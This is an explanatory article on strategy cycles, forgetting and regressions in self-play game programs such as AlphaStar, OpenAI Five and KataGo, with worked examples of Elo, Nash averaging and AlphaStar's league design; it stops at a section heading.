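# Strategy cycles and regressions in large game-playing systems trained by self-play

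## How self-play training works and how its progress is rated

In self-play training, a program learns a game by playing against itself or earlier versions of itself. The method dates back to at least 1992, when researchers at IBM used it for the backgammon program TD-Gammon. It became widely known in 2017 through AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the London company DeepMind. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program began with random moves, studied no human games, and after three days of self-play won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players. Over the next two years, companies and volunteer groups applied self-play to chess, the strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and a team version of the shooter Quake III Arena.

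Developers of these systems have described strategies that replaced one another in a cycle, tactics that disappeared and later returned, and new versions that played worse than old ones. Understanding these reports takes some knowledge of how a training run works and what progress ratings measure.

### Once round the loop

Each of these systems is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) clearly explains how the work is divided among machines. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that followed AlphaGo Zero.

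Machines called self-play workers load the latest network and play complete games with it on both sides. They send each finished game to the replay buffer, a fixed-size store of recent games in which each new game replaces the oldest. Meanwhile, a training machine draws batches of random positions from the buffer (2,048 per batch in ELF OpenGo). After each batch, it adjusts the network's parameters so that its predictions fit the recorded games slightly better. After 1,000 batches, it saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint. The workers load the new checkpoint and continue playing, so the next games used for training come from a slightly different player.

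AlphaGo Zero also had an evaluator, which played 400 games between each new checkpoint and the current one. The new checkpoint went to the self-play workers only if it won at least 55% of them. AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo dropped this test. KataGo, a Go program built by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, kept a milder version in which a candidate must win at least 100 of 200 games (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Without such a test, each new checkpoint starts generating training data even if it is worse than the one before.

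The buffer also means that a network learns mostly from games its recent predecessors played. ELF OpenGo's buffer held 500,000 games. Its workers produced about 13 games for every training batch, or roughly 13,000 between checkpoints, so the buffer covered about the last 38 checkpoints. A game took about an hour and a new checkpoint arrived every 10 to 15 minutes, so the network that began a game had usually been replaced before the game ended.

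### Policy, value and tree search

The Go and chess programs combine their network with a search. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to the earliest days of computer chess. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores each position. People wrote the evaluation function by hand for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while in the AlphaZero family a network learns it.

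Given a position, the network produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each possible move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The value is a number that estimates who is winning. In AlphaZero, it ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Tree search then puts both to work. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulated line of play at a time. Each line starts at the current position and at every step follows the move *c* with the highest score on this formula, which Wu gives for KataGo:

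$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions the search has found so far beyond the move, $P(c)$ is the policy's probability for it, $N(c)$ is the number of earlier visits to it, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to all moves available at that point. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits add up.

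Suppose the search has run 100 lines from some position. Move A has a policy probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, which gives it a score of about 0.17. Move B has a probability of 0.05, two visits and an average value of 0.05, but its score is about 0.23, so the search tries B next. It returns to A if B's average falls, but keeps visiting B if the results are good. When the search ends, the program normally plays the most visited move, though in self-play it often picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, to add variety. AlphaZero ran 800 lines per move during training, and ELF OpenGo ran 1,600.

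The visit counts are usually a better guide than the policy that started the search, because they include what the search found by looking ahead. That is where the learning comes from. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, train AlphaZero's network to make this quantity small:

$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

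The first term is the squared difference between the value *v* and the game's result *z*. The second is smallest when the policy **p** matches the shares of visits **π** from the search. The third discourages very large parameters. A better policy and value improve the search, which then produces better targets for further training.

If a good move has a probability near zero, it gets almost no visits, so it hardly appears in the training data and the network is unlikely to learn that the move is good. To counter this, AlphaZero and KataGo both add random noise to the policy at the start of each search. In KataGo, the noise makes up a quarter of the mixture.

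### Agents that learn without search

Tree search has to compute what follows from each move, and AlphaZero does this using the exact rules of the game. StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Quake III are much harder to search this way, because players see only part of the map, everyone acts at once, and the number of possible actions is enormous. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put that number at about 10²⁶ at each step for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. The agents for these games do not use tree search. The network receives the screen image, or a list of data in its place, and the policy picks an action directly.

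Self-play systems learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts and collects rewards, and the training step raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The expected reward comes from a value estimate, which is not used to choose actions during play. Because a win or loss comes only after thousands of actions, developers often add smaller rewards along the way. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes such rewards for OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that share one network. Its reward also counted events such as gathering resources and the deaths of characters.

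In OpenAI Five, "rollout" machines run the games, while other machines store the data in experience buffers and compute the updates. The rollout machines receive a new version of the parameters about once a minute. The latest version plays itself in 80% of games and older versions in the remaining 20%.

These agents tolerate old data far less well than the Go programs do. Berner and colleagues found that data only about eight versions out of date, a matter of minutes, significantly slowed early learning. The Go programs can use older games because each record contains the result of a search, which remains useful for training even if a somewhat older network played the game. OpenAI Five's method estimates how the current policy should change, and actions that an older policy chose are a poor basis for that estimate.

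Two of the video-game projects also trained more than one agent at a time. AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human games, then trained against a pool of opponents that grew as frozen copies of the agents were added. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training 30 agents in parallel to play Quake III. Agents were usually matched with players of similar skill, since they learn little from a game whose result is predictable, and modified copies of better agents replaced the weak ones.

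### An opponent that changes with the learner

In self-play, every update to the learner also updates its opponent. Which actions are good depends on what the opponent currently does, so the learner's problem changes during training, unlike in training against a fixed opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, self-play can lead a learner back to where it started. Suppose each new version plays whatever beats the previous one. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the third loses to the first. The learner never reaches the strategy that cannot be beaten on average, which is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about the StarCraft program, uses the same game to describe an agent "chasing its tail". One remedy, known as fictitious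 self-play, is to train against a mixture of all past versions.

Real training differs from the toy example in two ways. Updates are small, so the learner moves gradually toward an answer instead of jumping to it. Most games also reward skills that help against nearly every opponent. For example, a Go network that gets better at judging which stones will survive should beat most of its earlier versions, whatever their style. The only way to find out how much a given game works like rock-paper-scissors and how much it rewards general skill is to play many different checkpoints against each other.

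### Elo and TrueSkill

A network that plays itself wins half the points however strong it is, so its self-play results don't measure its progress. Developers therefore run separate matches between checkpoints, or against outside opponents, and convert the results into ratings.

The usual scale is Elo, after the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo. If player A stands *D* points above player B, the expected score of A is

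$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}, \qquad\text{or, turned round,}\qquad D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For a win rate of 60%, $p/(1-p)$ is 1.5, its logarithm is about 0.176, and *D* comes to about 70 points. AlphaGo Zero's 55% gate corresponds to a lead of 35. At the far end of the scale, an early version of ELF OpenGo beat Leela Zero, a volunteer-built Go program, by 980 games to 18. Tian and colleagues give the gap as approximately 700 points, and the formula gives 695. (Silver and colleagues print the curve with *e* in place of 10. Read literally, that would make a 60% win rate worth 162 points, so anyone who converts published Elo gaps back into win rates should check which form the developers used.)

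Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. The scale also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that rating differences can be added. If A is rated 70 points above B and B is 70 above C, then A should score about 69% against C, even if the two have never played each other. Rock-paper-scissors violates that assumption completely, which is why a rating that adds up each checkpoint's result against the previous one can mislead.

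A rating also measures a network together with its search. Tian and colleagues gained about 200 points by doubling the number of simulated lines per move, without changing the network. Two rating curves are comparable only if both networks used the same amount of search.

OpenAI used TrueSkill, a Microsoft rating system that serves the same purpose as Elo but also tracks the uncertainty of each rating and can handle teams. Berner and colleagues set the scale so that a random player has a rating of 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means a win rate of roughly 80%, equivalent to a lead of about 240 points in Elo. They rated OpenAI Five against a pool of fixed reference agents, so the standard of comparison stayed the same as the system trained.

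### The systems

Eight systems supply most of the published evidence on cycles and regressions, and their computing resources differ widely. ELF OpenGo ran on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs), while KataGo used no more than 28 at a time. Leela Zero had no data centre. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) notes that its contributors donated time on their own GPUs and that the approach worked for chess as well as Go. In the table, a TPU is Google's own chip for neural networks, and a petaflop/s-day is the work done in one day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

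| System | Game | Developer | Years | Scale and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | DeepMind | 2019 | 12 agents on 32 TPUs each, 44 days; almost 900 saved players |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | OpenAI | 2018–2019 | about 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months; up to 1,536 GPUs for updates alone |
| Capture the Flag agents ("FTW") | Quake III Arena | DeepMind | 2018 | 30 agents in one population; thousands of games in parallel |
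| ELF OpenGo | Go | Facebook | 2018–2019 | 2,000 GPUs for self-play, about 16 days; 20 million games |
| Leela Zero | Go | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers | from 2017 | donated GPU time over several years |
| Minigo | Go | Minigo team | 2018 | open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero |
| KataGo | Go | David Wu, Jane Street | from 2019 | at most 28 GPUs, 19 days; 4.2 million games (first main run) |
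| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | volunteers | from 2018 | donated GPU time |

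## Cycles, forgetting, regressions and abandoned tactics defined

When developers play every saved checkpoint against every other, the win rates form a table called a payoff matrix. With checkpoints numbered in the order training produced them, the entry $P_{ij}$ is the share of games that checkpoint *i* wins against checkpoint *j*, counting a draw as half a win. The matrix shows which checkpoints beat which but not how they played, so it can settle only some questions about a training run.

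Published accounts often conflate cycling, forgetting and rings of players who beat one another, though each is different and needs its own evidence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes cycling in self-play as behaviour in which agents may forget how to play against earlier versions of themselves. Vinyals and colleagues write that self-play may "chase cycles", and illustrate this with three players, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

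### Four events

Forgetting means that a later checkpoint *t* loses to an opponent *k* that an earlier checkpoint *s* could beat, so $P_{sk} > 0.5$ and $P_{tk} < 0.5$. Two cells of the matrix are sufficient to show this, provided each is estimated from enough games. The opponent can be an old checkpoint or an outside program.

A regression is a fall in strength against a fixed set of opponents. Choose the opponents and their weights $w_k$ in advance, and compute

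$$S_t = \sum_k w_k P_{tk}.$$

The system has regressed if $S_t$ is lower than $S_s$ for some earlier checkpoint *s*. An agent whose win rate against every opponent falls from 90% to 70% has regressed, but it hasn't forgotten how to beat any of them.

In a strategy cycle, training moves through counter-strategies and returns to a strategy it had left because that strategy now wins again. To establish a cycle, researchers need game records in which the strategy is common, then rare, then common again. They also need match results showing that the strategy loses to the checkpoints that replaced it and beats the checkpoints that came just before its return. Without those results, the return could be drift, as when a Go program switches between two equally good openings.

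A faded tactic is a behaviour that was common at one stage of training and rare afterwards, regardless of how the system's playing strength changed. Only counts of the behaviour in game records can establish that it faded.

Each of these events can occur without the others, except that a strategy cycle always includes forgetting, because some checkpoint beat the old strategy and a later one loses to it. A cycle need not include a regression. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, every version scores 50% against an equal mixture of the three moves, however long training cycles through them.

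### Two hard cases

Suppose a StarCraft agent wins for a week with a rush, an all-out attack in the first minutes, and then drops it because a slower opening wins more often. The rush is now an abandoned tactic. Playing the old rushing checkpoint against the current agent tests whether the agent has also forgotten how to defend against it. If the current agent wins, it has not lost the ability to beat the rush. If the rush wins, and some checkpoint in between could stop it, the agent has forgotten the defence. This can easily happen, since training doesn't reward the defence once no opponent tries a rush. The change is part of a strategy cycle only if later checkpoints take up the rush again and beat the agents of that time with it.

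The other case is a checkpoint that loses to one old version but beats all the rest by more than before. Suppose an earlier checkpoint scored 55% against each of ten old versions, and a later one scores 40% against one of them and 70% against the other nine, for an average of 67%. The later checkpoint has forgotten how to beat one opponent but has not regressed. It would count as a regression only if that opponent carried more than half the total weight in the average. Such a weighting would be odd as a measure of general progress, but sensible if the agent had to face people who could study its games and pick the strategy that beats it.

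### Four checkpoints and a misleading rating

Consider a run with four checkpoints, each of which beats its predecessor 60% of the time. The full matrix, in percent, looks like this:

| | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | – | 40 | 40 | 70 | 50.0 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 60 | – | 40 | 40 | 46.7 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 60 | 60 | – | 40 | 53.3 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 30 | 60 | 60 | – | 50.0 |

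Self-play Elo uses only the three results between neighbouring checkpoints. Each result adds 70.4 points, so checkpoint 4 is rated 211 points above checkpoint 1. The odds multiply to $1.5^3 = 3.375$, which predicts a win rate of 77%, but checkpoint 4 wins only 30% of its games against checkpoint 1. It has forgotten how to beat an opponent that checkpoints 2 and 3 could both beat. It has also regressed against checkpoints 1 and 2 as fixed opponents, with a win rate of 45% compared with checkpoint 3's 60%.

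Tian and colleagues give two reasons why self-play Elo is inflated. The rating rises as long as each model beats the one just before it, regardless of its results against older ones. It also tends to rise faster when developers compare checkpoints at shorter intervals. If Elo's assumptions held exactly, the interval would make no difference, because many small gains would add up to the same total as a few large ones. If the rating does rise faster with more frequent comparisons, that is a sign that the assumptions do not hold exactly.

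Acceptance tests like AlphaGo Zero's also inflate ratings. A candidate no stronger than the current network will pass by luck about one time in 40, and each such pass adds at least 35 points to the chained rating.

The simplest remedy is to fit Elo ratings to every pairing in the matrix. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that each player's predicted total score then equals its actual total. Checkpoints 1 and 4 have the same total, so they get the same rating and the 211-point gap disappears.

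Ordinary Elo still has a weakness: ratings depend on which checkpoints are in the pool. Adding nine more copies of checkpoint 2 raises checkpoint 4's average to 57.5% and lowers checkpoint 1's to 42.5%, although none of the checkpoints has changed. This matters for training runs because checkpoints saved minutes apart are nearly identical.

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose in the same paper, removes that dependence. It first converts each win rate to log-odds, $A_{ij} = \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}$, so 60% becomes 0.405 and 70% becomes 0.847. It then finds a mixture $\mathbf{p}^*$ of checkpoints that no single checkpoint beats on average. This mixture is a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Each checkpoint's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture, $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{p}^*$.

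In the example, the mixture is 24.5% checkpoint 1, 51% checkpoint 3 and 24.5% checkpoint 4. Checkpoint 4 gains 0.511 × 0.405 from playing checkpoint 3 and loses 0.245 × 0.847 to checkpoint 1. The two amounts cancel, so its rating is zero. Checkpoints 1 and 3 also come out at zero, and checkpoint 2 at −0.21, or about 36 Elo points lower. Nash averaging thus finds no progress between the first checkpoint and the last, and the first still holds a quarter of the mixture. Extra copies of checkpoint 2 would leave all of this unchanged. (According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), the method rediscovered a voting rule known as maximal lotteries and extended it to more general payoffs.)

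ELF OpenGo's developers plotted both kinds of rating, and Nash averaging showed a loss of skill that self-play Elo did not. But a small change in results can sharply change the Nash ratings. If checkpoint 4 won 49% against checkpoint 1 instead of 30%, checkpoint 3 would still have a rating of zero. At 51%, checkpoint 4 beats every other checkpoint, the whole mixture shifts to it, and checkpoint 3 drops by 70 Elo points. A few hundred games are too few to distinguish 49% from 51%. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these jumps, and call Nash "a harsh master" because it rates every player against the most difficult opposition. In the hard case of the ten old versions, one bad match-up could cancel all the credit for nine better ones.

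### Rings of players and paths of training

Checkpoints 1, 2 and 4 in the example form an intransitive triple, in which 2 beats 1, 4 beats 2, and 1 beats 4. The triple alone is not a strategy cycle, because training has not yet returned to an earlier style of play. The run would contain a cycle if checkpoint 5 went back to playing like checkpoint 1 because that style beats checkpoint 4. If checkpoint 5 instead beat all four earlier checkpoints with a new style, the triple would still be in the matrix, but the run would contain no cycle.

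A triple can exist among players that no training run connects. Balduzzi and colleagues compare Zen, a separately developed Go program, with two variants of AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network. The value variant beat the policy variant 70% of the time, the policy variant beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value variant 60% of the time. Counts of triples in AlphaStar's league therefore do not show by themselves that training went through a cycle.

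Developers can also miss a cycle that exists. If a learner goes from rock to paper to scissors and back, and its developers save only every third version, the saved versions will all be identical rock players, with no triple among them. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) similarly point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that an agent that seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing.

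Some triples look intransitive only by chance. If three checkpoints are equally strong, each match is a coin flip, and two of the eight possible outcomes form a ring, so a quarter of such triples will look intransitive. Chance can also reverse a small but real advantage when matches are short. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Game Arena*, a report on contests between language models, that a few thousand interactions are far too few for statistical significance in games with a lot of luck. They had each pair of models play 20,000 hands of poker.

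Evidence about the path of training has to come from measurements over time. *GARIP* (2026) trains a fresh opponent against a frozen copy of the learner at several points in training and records how often the opponent wins. This rate fell from 0.52 to 0.35 to 0.28 in one game but stayed at 0.79 in Connect Four, which the paper interprets as convergence and cycling respectively. The falling rate is good evidence of progress, but the constant rate is weaker evidence of a cycle, since a learner that was merely stuck would also remain easy to exploit. Distinguishing the two would require records of what the learner played.

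### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

How likely self-play is to cycle depends partly on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues treat a game as a function $\phi(v,w)$ that gives agent *v*'s advantage over agent *w*, with $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. In a transitive game, each agent has a rating *f* and the advantage is the difference, $f(v)-f(w)$. In a cyclic game, every agent's advantages and disadvantages average out to zero. Their theorem states that every such game is the sum of one part of each kind:

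$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v)-f(w)\big] + c(v,w).$$

Here $f(v)$ is *v*'s average advantage over the whole population, and $c$ is the remainder. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains why the split is unique. Averaging over all opponents reduces any cyclic part to zero, which leaves only one possible *f*, apart from an added constant.

The transitive ratings of the four checkpoints are +1.6, −17.6, +17.6 and −1.6 Elo points, which puts checkpoint 4 about three points below checkpoint 1. The cyclic part accounts for about 95% of the matrix, measured by squared log-odds.

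The split between transitive and cyclic parts depends on the population, so adding copies of one checkpoint would change it. There can also be a cyclic part when no agents beat each other in a loop. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all 60% of the time. The order is clear, but A's lead over C is smaller than the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, and the difference goes into the cyclic part. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo fails to extract the transitive part of some simple transitive games. A large cyclic part is therefore weaker evidence of a strategy cycle than an intransitive triple is.

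Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues use the disc game to show what self-play does in a purely cyclic game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and the payoff to agent $v$ against agent $w$ is $v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$. An agent beats every opponent that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so a learner can always beat its current self by moving clockwise. Each version beats the previous one, but after a full turn the learner is back where it started.

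Checkpoints within half a turn of one another can still be ranked perfectly. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) derives a more general result, that populations of similar agents are highly transitive in expectation. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually similar, so matches between them are unlikely to reveal a cycle.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for general skill, and width for the amount of intransitivity at that level. The top is narrow because few strategies are excellent, and the bottom because few lose to everyone. Many styles of similar strength lie in between and counter one another. If this is right, a learner that starts from random play has to pass through the wide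 middle, while one that starts from human games or uses search enters higher up and needs less protection against cycles.

Part of the evidence for cycles is a theorem. Suppose each player can send *n* bits of information through its moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Then the game contains every possible pattern of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies, including a cycle of that length. In the proof, each strategy uses its early moves to signal an identity number. Both players then look up which strategy is assigned the win and play to produce that result. In Go, this gives a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. However, these strategies lose on purpose when assigned a loss, so training a program to win is unlikely to produce them.

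The experiments are more relevant. Czarnecki and colleagues built roughly 1,000 agents for each of several small games, such as Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, by varying the depth and random seed of search programs. They programmed some of the agents to lose. To measure width, they found the Nash equilibrium, set aside the agents in it as one cluster, and repeated this with the rest. In the four-checkpoint example, checkpoints 1, 3 and 4 form the first cluster and checkpoint 2 the second. The clusters were largest among agents of middling strength. In simulated training, small populations of opponents led to cycles, while populations above a critical size almost always led to the best strategies.

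The paper's supplement contains the most serious objections. AlphaStar's league also had the spinning-top shape, but its agents were a heavily skewed sample. The earliest ones looked as if they were trying to lose, because training had prepared every later agent to beat them. The supplement also shows that random games have the same shape. If each player's strength is drawn from a bell curve and random noise is added to every pairing, the middle is wide because most of the players are there. The paper presents this as a model of real games, but it also means that a spinning top can appear without a rich variety of middling styles. The small boards raise another doubt, because a search deep enough to solve 3×3 Go plays the same way whatever its random seed. This probably helps to narrow the top, and no program has solved full-size Go.

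Studies of human play have found a similar shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in three collections of online chess games, using both Nash clusters and counts of triples. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most intransitivity in the middle of the rating range. The random-game objection applies to any such test that samples more players from the middle of the range than from the ends.

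Newer evidence is mostly indirect. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) compared a standard rating model with one that allows for intransitivity. The standard model predicted professional tennis matches slightly better (65.8% correct against 65.2%), whereas StarCraft II showed clear intransitivity. The paper suggests that tennis professionals have had to remove their weaknesses, which fits a narrow top, but also that tennis offers fewer strategic choices. It did not test lower-level tennis, where the hypothesis predicts more intransitivity.

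Two recent self-play projects published matrices of results between their own checkpoints. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a superhuman program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. They played 22 checkpoints against each other, with at least 2,000 games per pair, and later ones generally won. They attribute this to a training method that damps cyclical learning by matching the size of updates to the strength of a penalty that restrains the policy. The matrix is good evidence of steady progress in a game where bluffing might have produced cycles. Without a comparable matrix from an undamped run, however, it is not evidence that the damping was responsible.

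In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones. Each win rate comes from 200 rallies, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about seven points either way, and an earlier checkpoint's narrow win may be chance. Training against only recent opponents stopped helping after about 3 million steps. With older opponents added, improvement continued until 5 or 6 million steps.

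## Strategy cycles in AlphaStar's StarCraft league

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that an early version of AlphaStar had beaten two professional StarCraft II players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. StarCraft II has three races, Terran, Zerg and Protoss, each with its own units and buildings. The AlphaStar agents in these matches played only Protoss, on a single map, and had trained for 14 days in a league of current and past agents.

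Early in those 14 days, agents favoured very quick attacks with Photon Cannons, fixed guns that can be built beside the enemy's base, or with Dark Templars, soldiers that most units cannot see. Later agents dropped these rushes. Some built extra workers to strengthen their economy, and others sacrificed two Oracles, which are flying raiders, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

The rushes fell out of use, and DeepMind did not report that they returned, so this is not a reported strategy cycle. DeepMind compared the change to the way human players have learned to counter once-popular strategies since the game came out, which would make it one-way progress. As evidence, it reported that the newest agents had the most weight in the Nash equilibrium among the saved agents, which is the mixture of agents that is hardest to exploit. It gave no results for the old rushing agents against the final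 ones, so it is unclear whether the final agents could still stop a cannon rush, and the same question came up with the next version.

### Twelve agents and almost 900 saved players

The version that Vinyals and colleagues described in October 2019 played all three races and saw the map through a camera view, as human players do. DeepMind had also redesigned the league. A self-play agent mostly practices the strategies that are easier to improve. The neglected strategies then do worse, so the agent has even less reason to use them. DeepMind reported that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong StarCraft agents.

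DeepMind's remedy was to train some agents to find weaknesses in others. The new league trained 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 checkpoints, called players. Three agents were main agents, one for each race, which later played against people. Three main exploiters trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters trained against all the saved players to find strategies that none of them could beat.

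A main exploiter trains until it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or for 4 billion steps (about 22 hours). A frozen copy of it then joins the league, and the exploiter restarts from the network trained to imitate human games. A league exploiter trains until it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or for 2 billion steps. After each save, it has a 25% chance of restarting from the same imitation network. Main agents never restart, and they save a copy every 2 billion steps.

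Vinyals and colleagues do not report how many exploiters reached the 70% mark, but the size of the league allows a rough estimate. If every exploiter had run to its time limit, the league would have gained 10.5 players per 2 billion steps: three from the main agents, six from the league exploiters and an average of 1.5 from the main exploiters. A main agent saved about two copies a day, so 44 days would have produced about 920 players. The actual total was almost 900, so most exploiters probably reached the time limit first. They could still have been useful opponents. For example, an exploiter that beats the Zerg main agent almost every time but loses to the other two has found a weakness without reaching the mark.

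Czarnecki and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AlphaStar, give a theoretical reason to train against such specialists. They sort strategies into the Nash clusters described earlier, from strongest to weakest. They prove that if the pool of opponents contains every member of some cluster, any new strategy that beats the whole pool must belong to a stronger cluster. If the pool lacks some members, the learner may instead find a strategy that beats the members present but is no stronger overall. Exploiters are one way to find the missing members. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a league will improve, however, because the learner might not find a strategy that beats the whole pool. Nor can anyone check whether the pool contains a whole cluster in a game as large as StarCraft.

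### How a main agent chooses its opponents

Fictitious self-play chooses each opponent uniformly at random from all past versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of all versions approaches a Nash equilibrium, provided each new version is a best response to the mixture before it. The guarantee applies to the mixture, so the latest version may still have weaknesses when it plays alone.

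The method also wastes games. After a few weeks, an agent beats most of its old versions almost every time and learns little from doing so again. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponent *B* for agent *A* with probability

$$\Pr(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p,$$

where $x_B$ is *A*'s win rate against *B* and the sum runs over all candidate opponents. A larger *p* concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents.

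If the agent beats three opponents 95%, 70% and 30% of the time and *p* is 2, their weights are 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.7² = 0.49, which add up to 0.5825. Dividing each weight by this total gives the shares in the third column. The last column shows an alternative weighting, $x(1-x)$, which gives the most weight to opponents of similar strength. The league uses it for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling.

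| Agent's win rate | Fictitious self-play | Prioritised, (1 − x)² | Prioritised, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 70% | 33% | 15% | 45% |
| 30% | 33% | 84% | 45% |

The difference matters more in a large league. Suppose an agent beats each of 400 old players 95% of the time but each of five exploiters only 30% of the time. Under fictitious self-play, it plays about 1% of its games against the exploiters, and learning to beat them 95% of the time would raise its average win rate by less than one percentage point. Under the squared weighting, it plays 71% of its games against them.

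Prioritised play also responds to forgetting. An opponent that loses every game to the agent has a weight of zero, so the agent stops meeting it in this part of training. But separate machines keep running evaluation matches between the agent and the saved players. If the agent's win rate against an old player drops from 100% to 60%, that player's weight rises from zero to 0.16, and the agent starts practising against it again.

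Main agents play 35% of their games against the latest main agents of all three races (self-play) and 50% in prioritised play against all past players. The remaining 15% is prioritised play against past main exploiters and "forgotten" players, which are old main agents that the current one can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten players or strong exploiters, this 15% also goes to self-play.

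### What the ablation measured

Vinyals and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system at a time, to find out what each kind of opponent contributes. They used only Protoss agents, one map and no exploiters, and stopped training after 10 billion steps, roughly a twentieth of the full run. The mixed scheme split its games equally between self-play and prioritised play, as a main agent in the full league does when it has nothing to relearn.

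AlphaStar's developers rated each method in 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. They measured forgetting by taking the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging it over the training run.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
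| Latest version only (naive self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half prioritised, half latest version | 1,540 | 71% |

Naive self-play was almost as strong as the mixed scheme, only 21 Elo points behind. That gap gives the mixed agent an expected win rate of 53% on the usual Elo scale, or 51% on the curve that Vinyals and colleagues print, which has *e* in place of 10. But the self-play agent typically lost to at least one of its past versions, while the mixed agent beat all of its own by a wide margin, a difference that the Elo ratings alone don't show.

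An agent can score low on this measure without forgetting anything. If it had stopped improving, it would win about 50% of its games against its latest copy. A lack of improvement is unlikely to explain the result here, because fictitious self-play gained much less Elo and still scored 69%.

The forgetting was mild, though. An agent going through a pure rock-paper-scissors cycle would sometimes lose every game against one of its old versions, but this agent lost only about 54% of its games against the old version that beat it most often. The run was also short. On the full league's schedule, a main agent would save only five copies in 10 billion steps, which leaves little time for a strategy to disappear and return. The experiment is therefore evidence that naive self-play causes forgetting in StarCraft and that playing past versions helps, but it didn't test for strategy cycles. The 11,000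 games make each rating precise, but they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

Exploiters made a much larger difference to strength. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. However, each added agent also added computing power. The test opponents also included 20 league exploiters from the full run, which may have favoured main agents that had trained against exploiters.

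Human games contributed even more. Without human data, the agent reached only 149. Starting from the imitation network brought it to 1,020, and a penalty for straying from human play raised that to 1,400. Rewards for following opening plans sampled from human games accounted for the rest. DeepMind says this use of human data also guards against forgetting. Since all four methods in the table used human data this way, the experiment does not measure how much a league alone would prevent forgetting.

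### Three million intransitive triples

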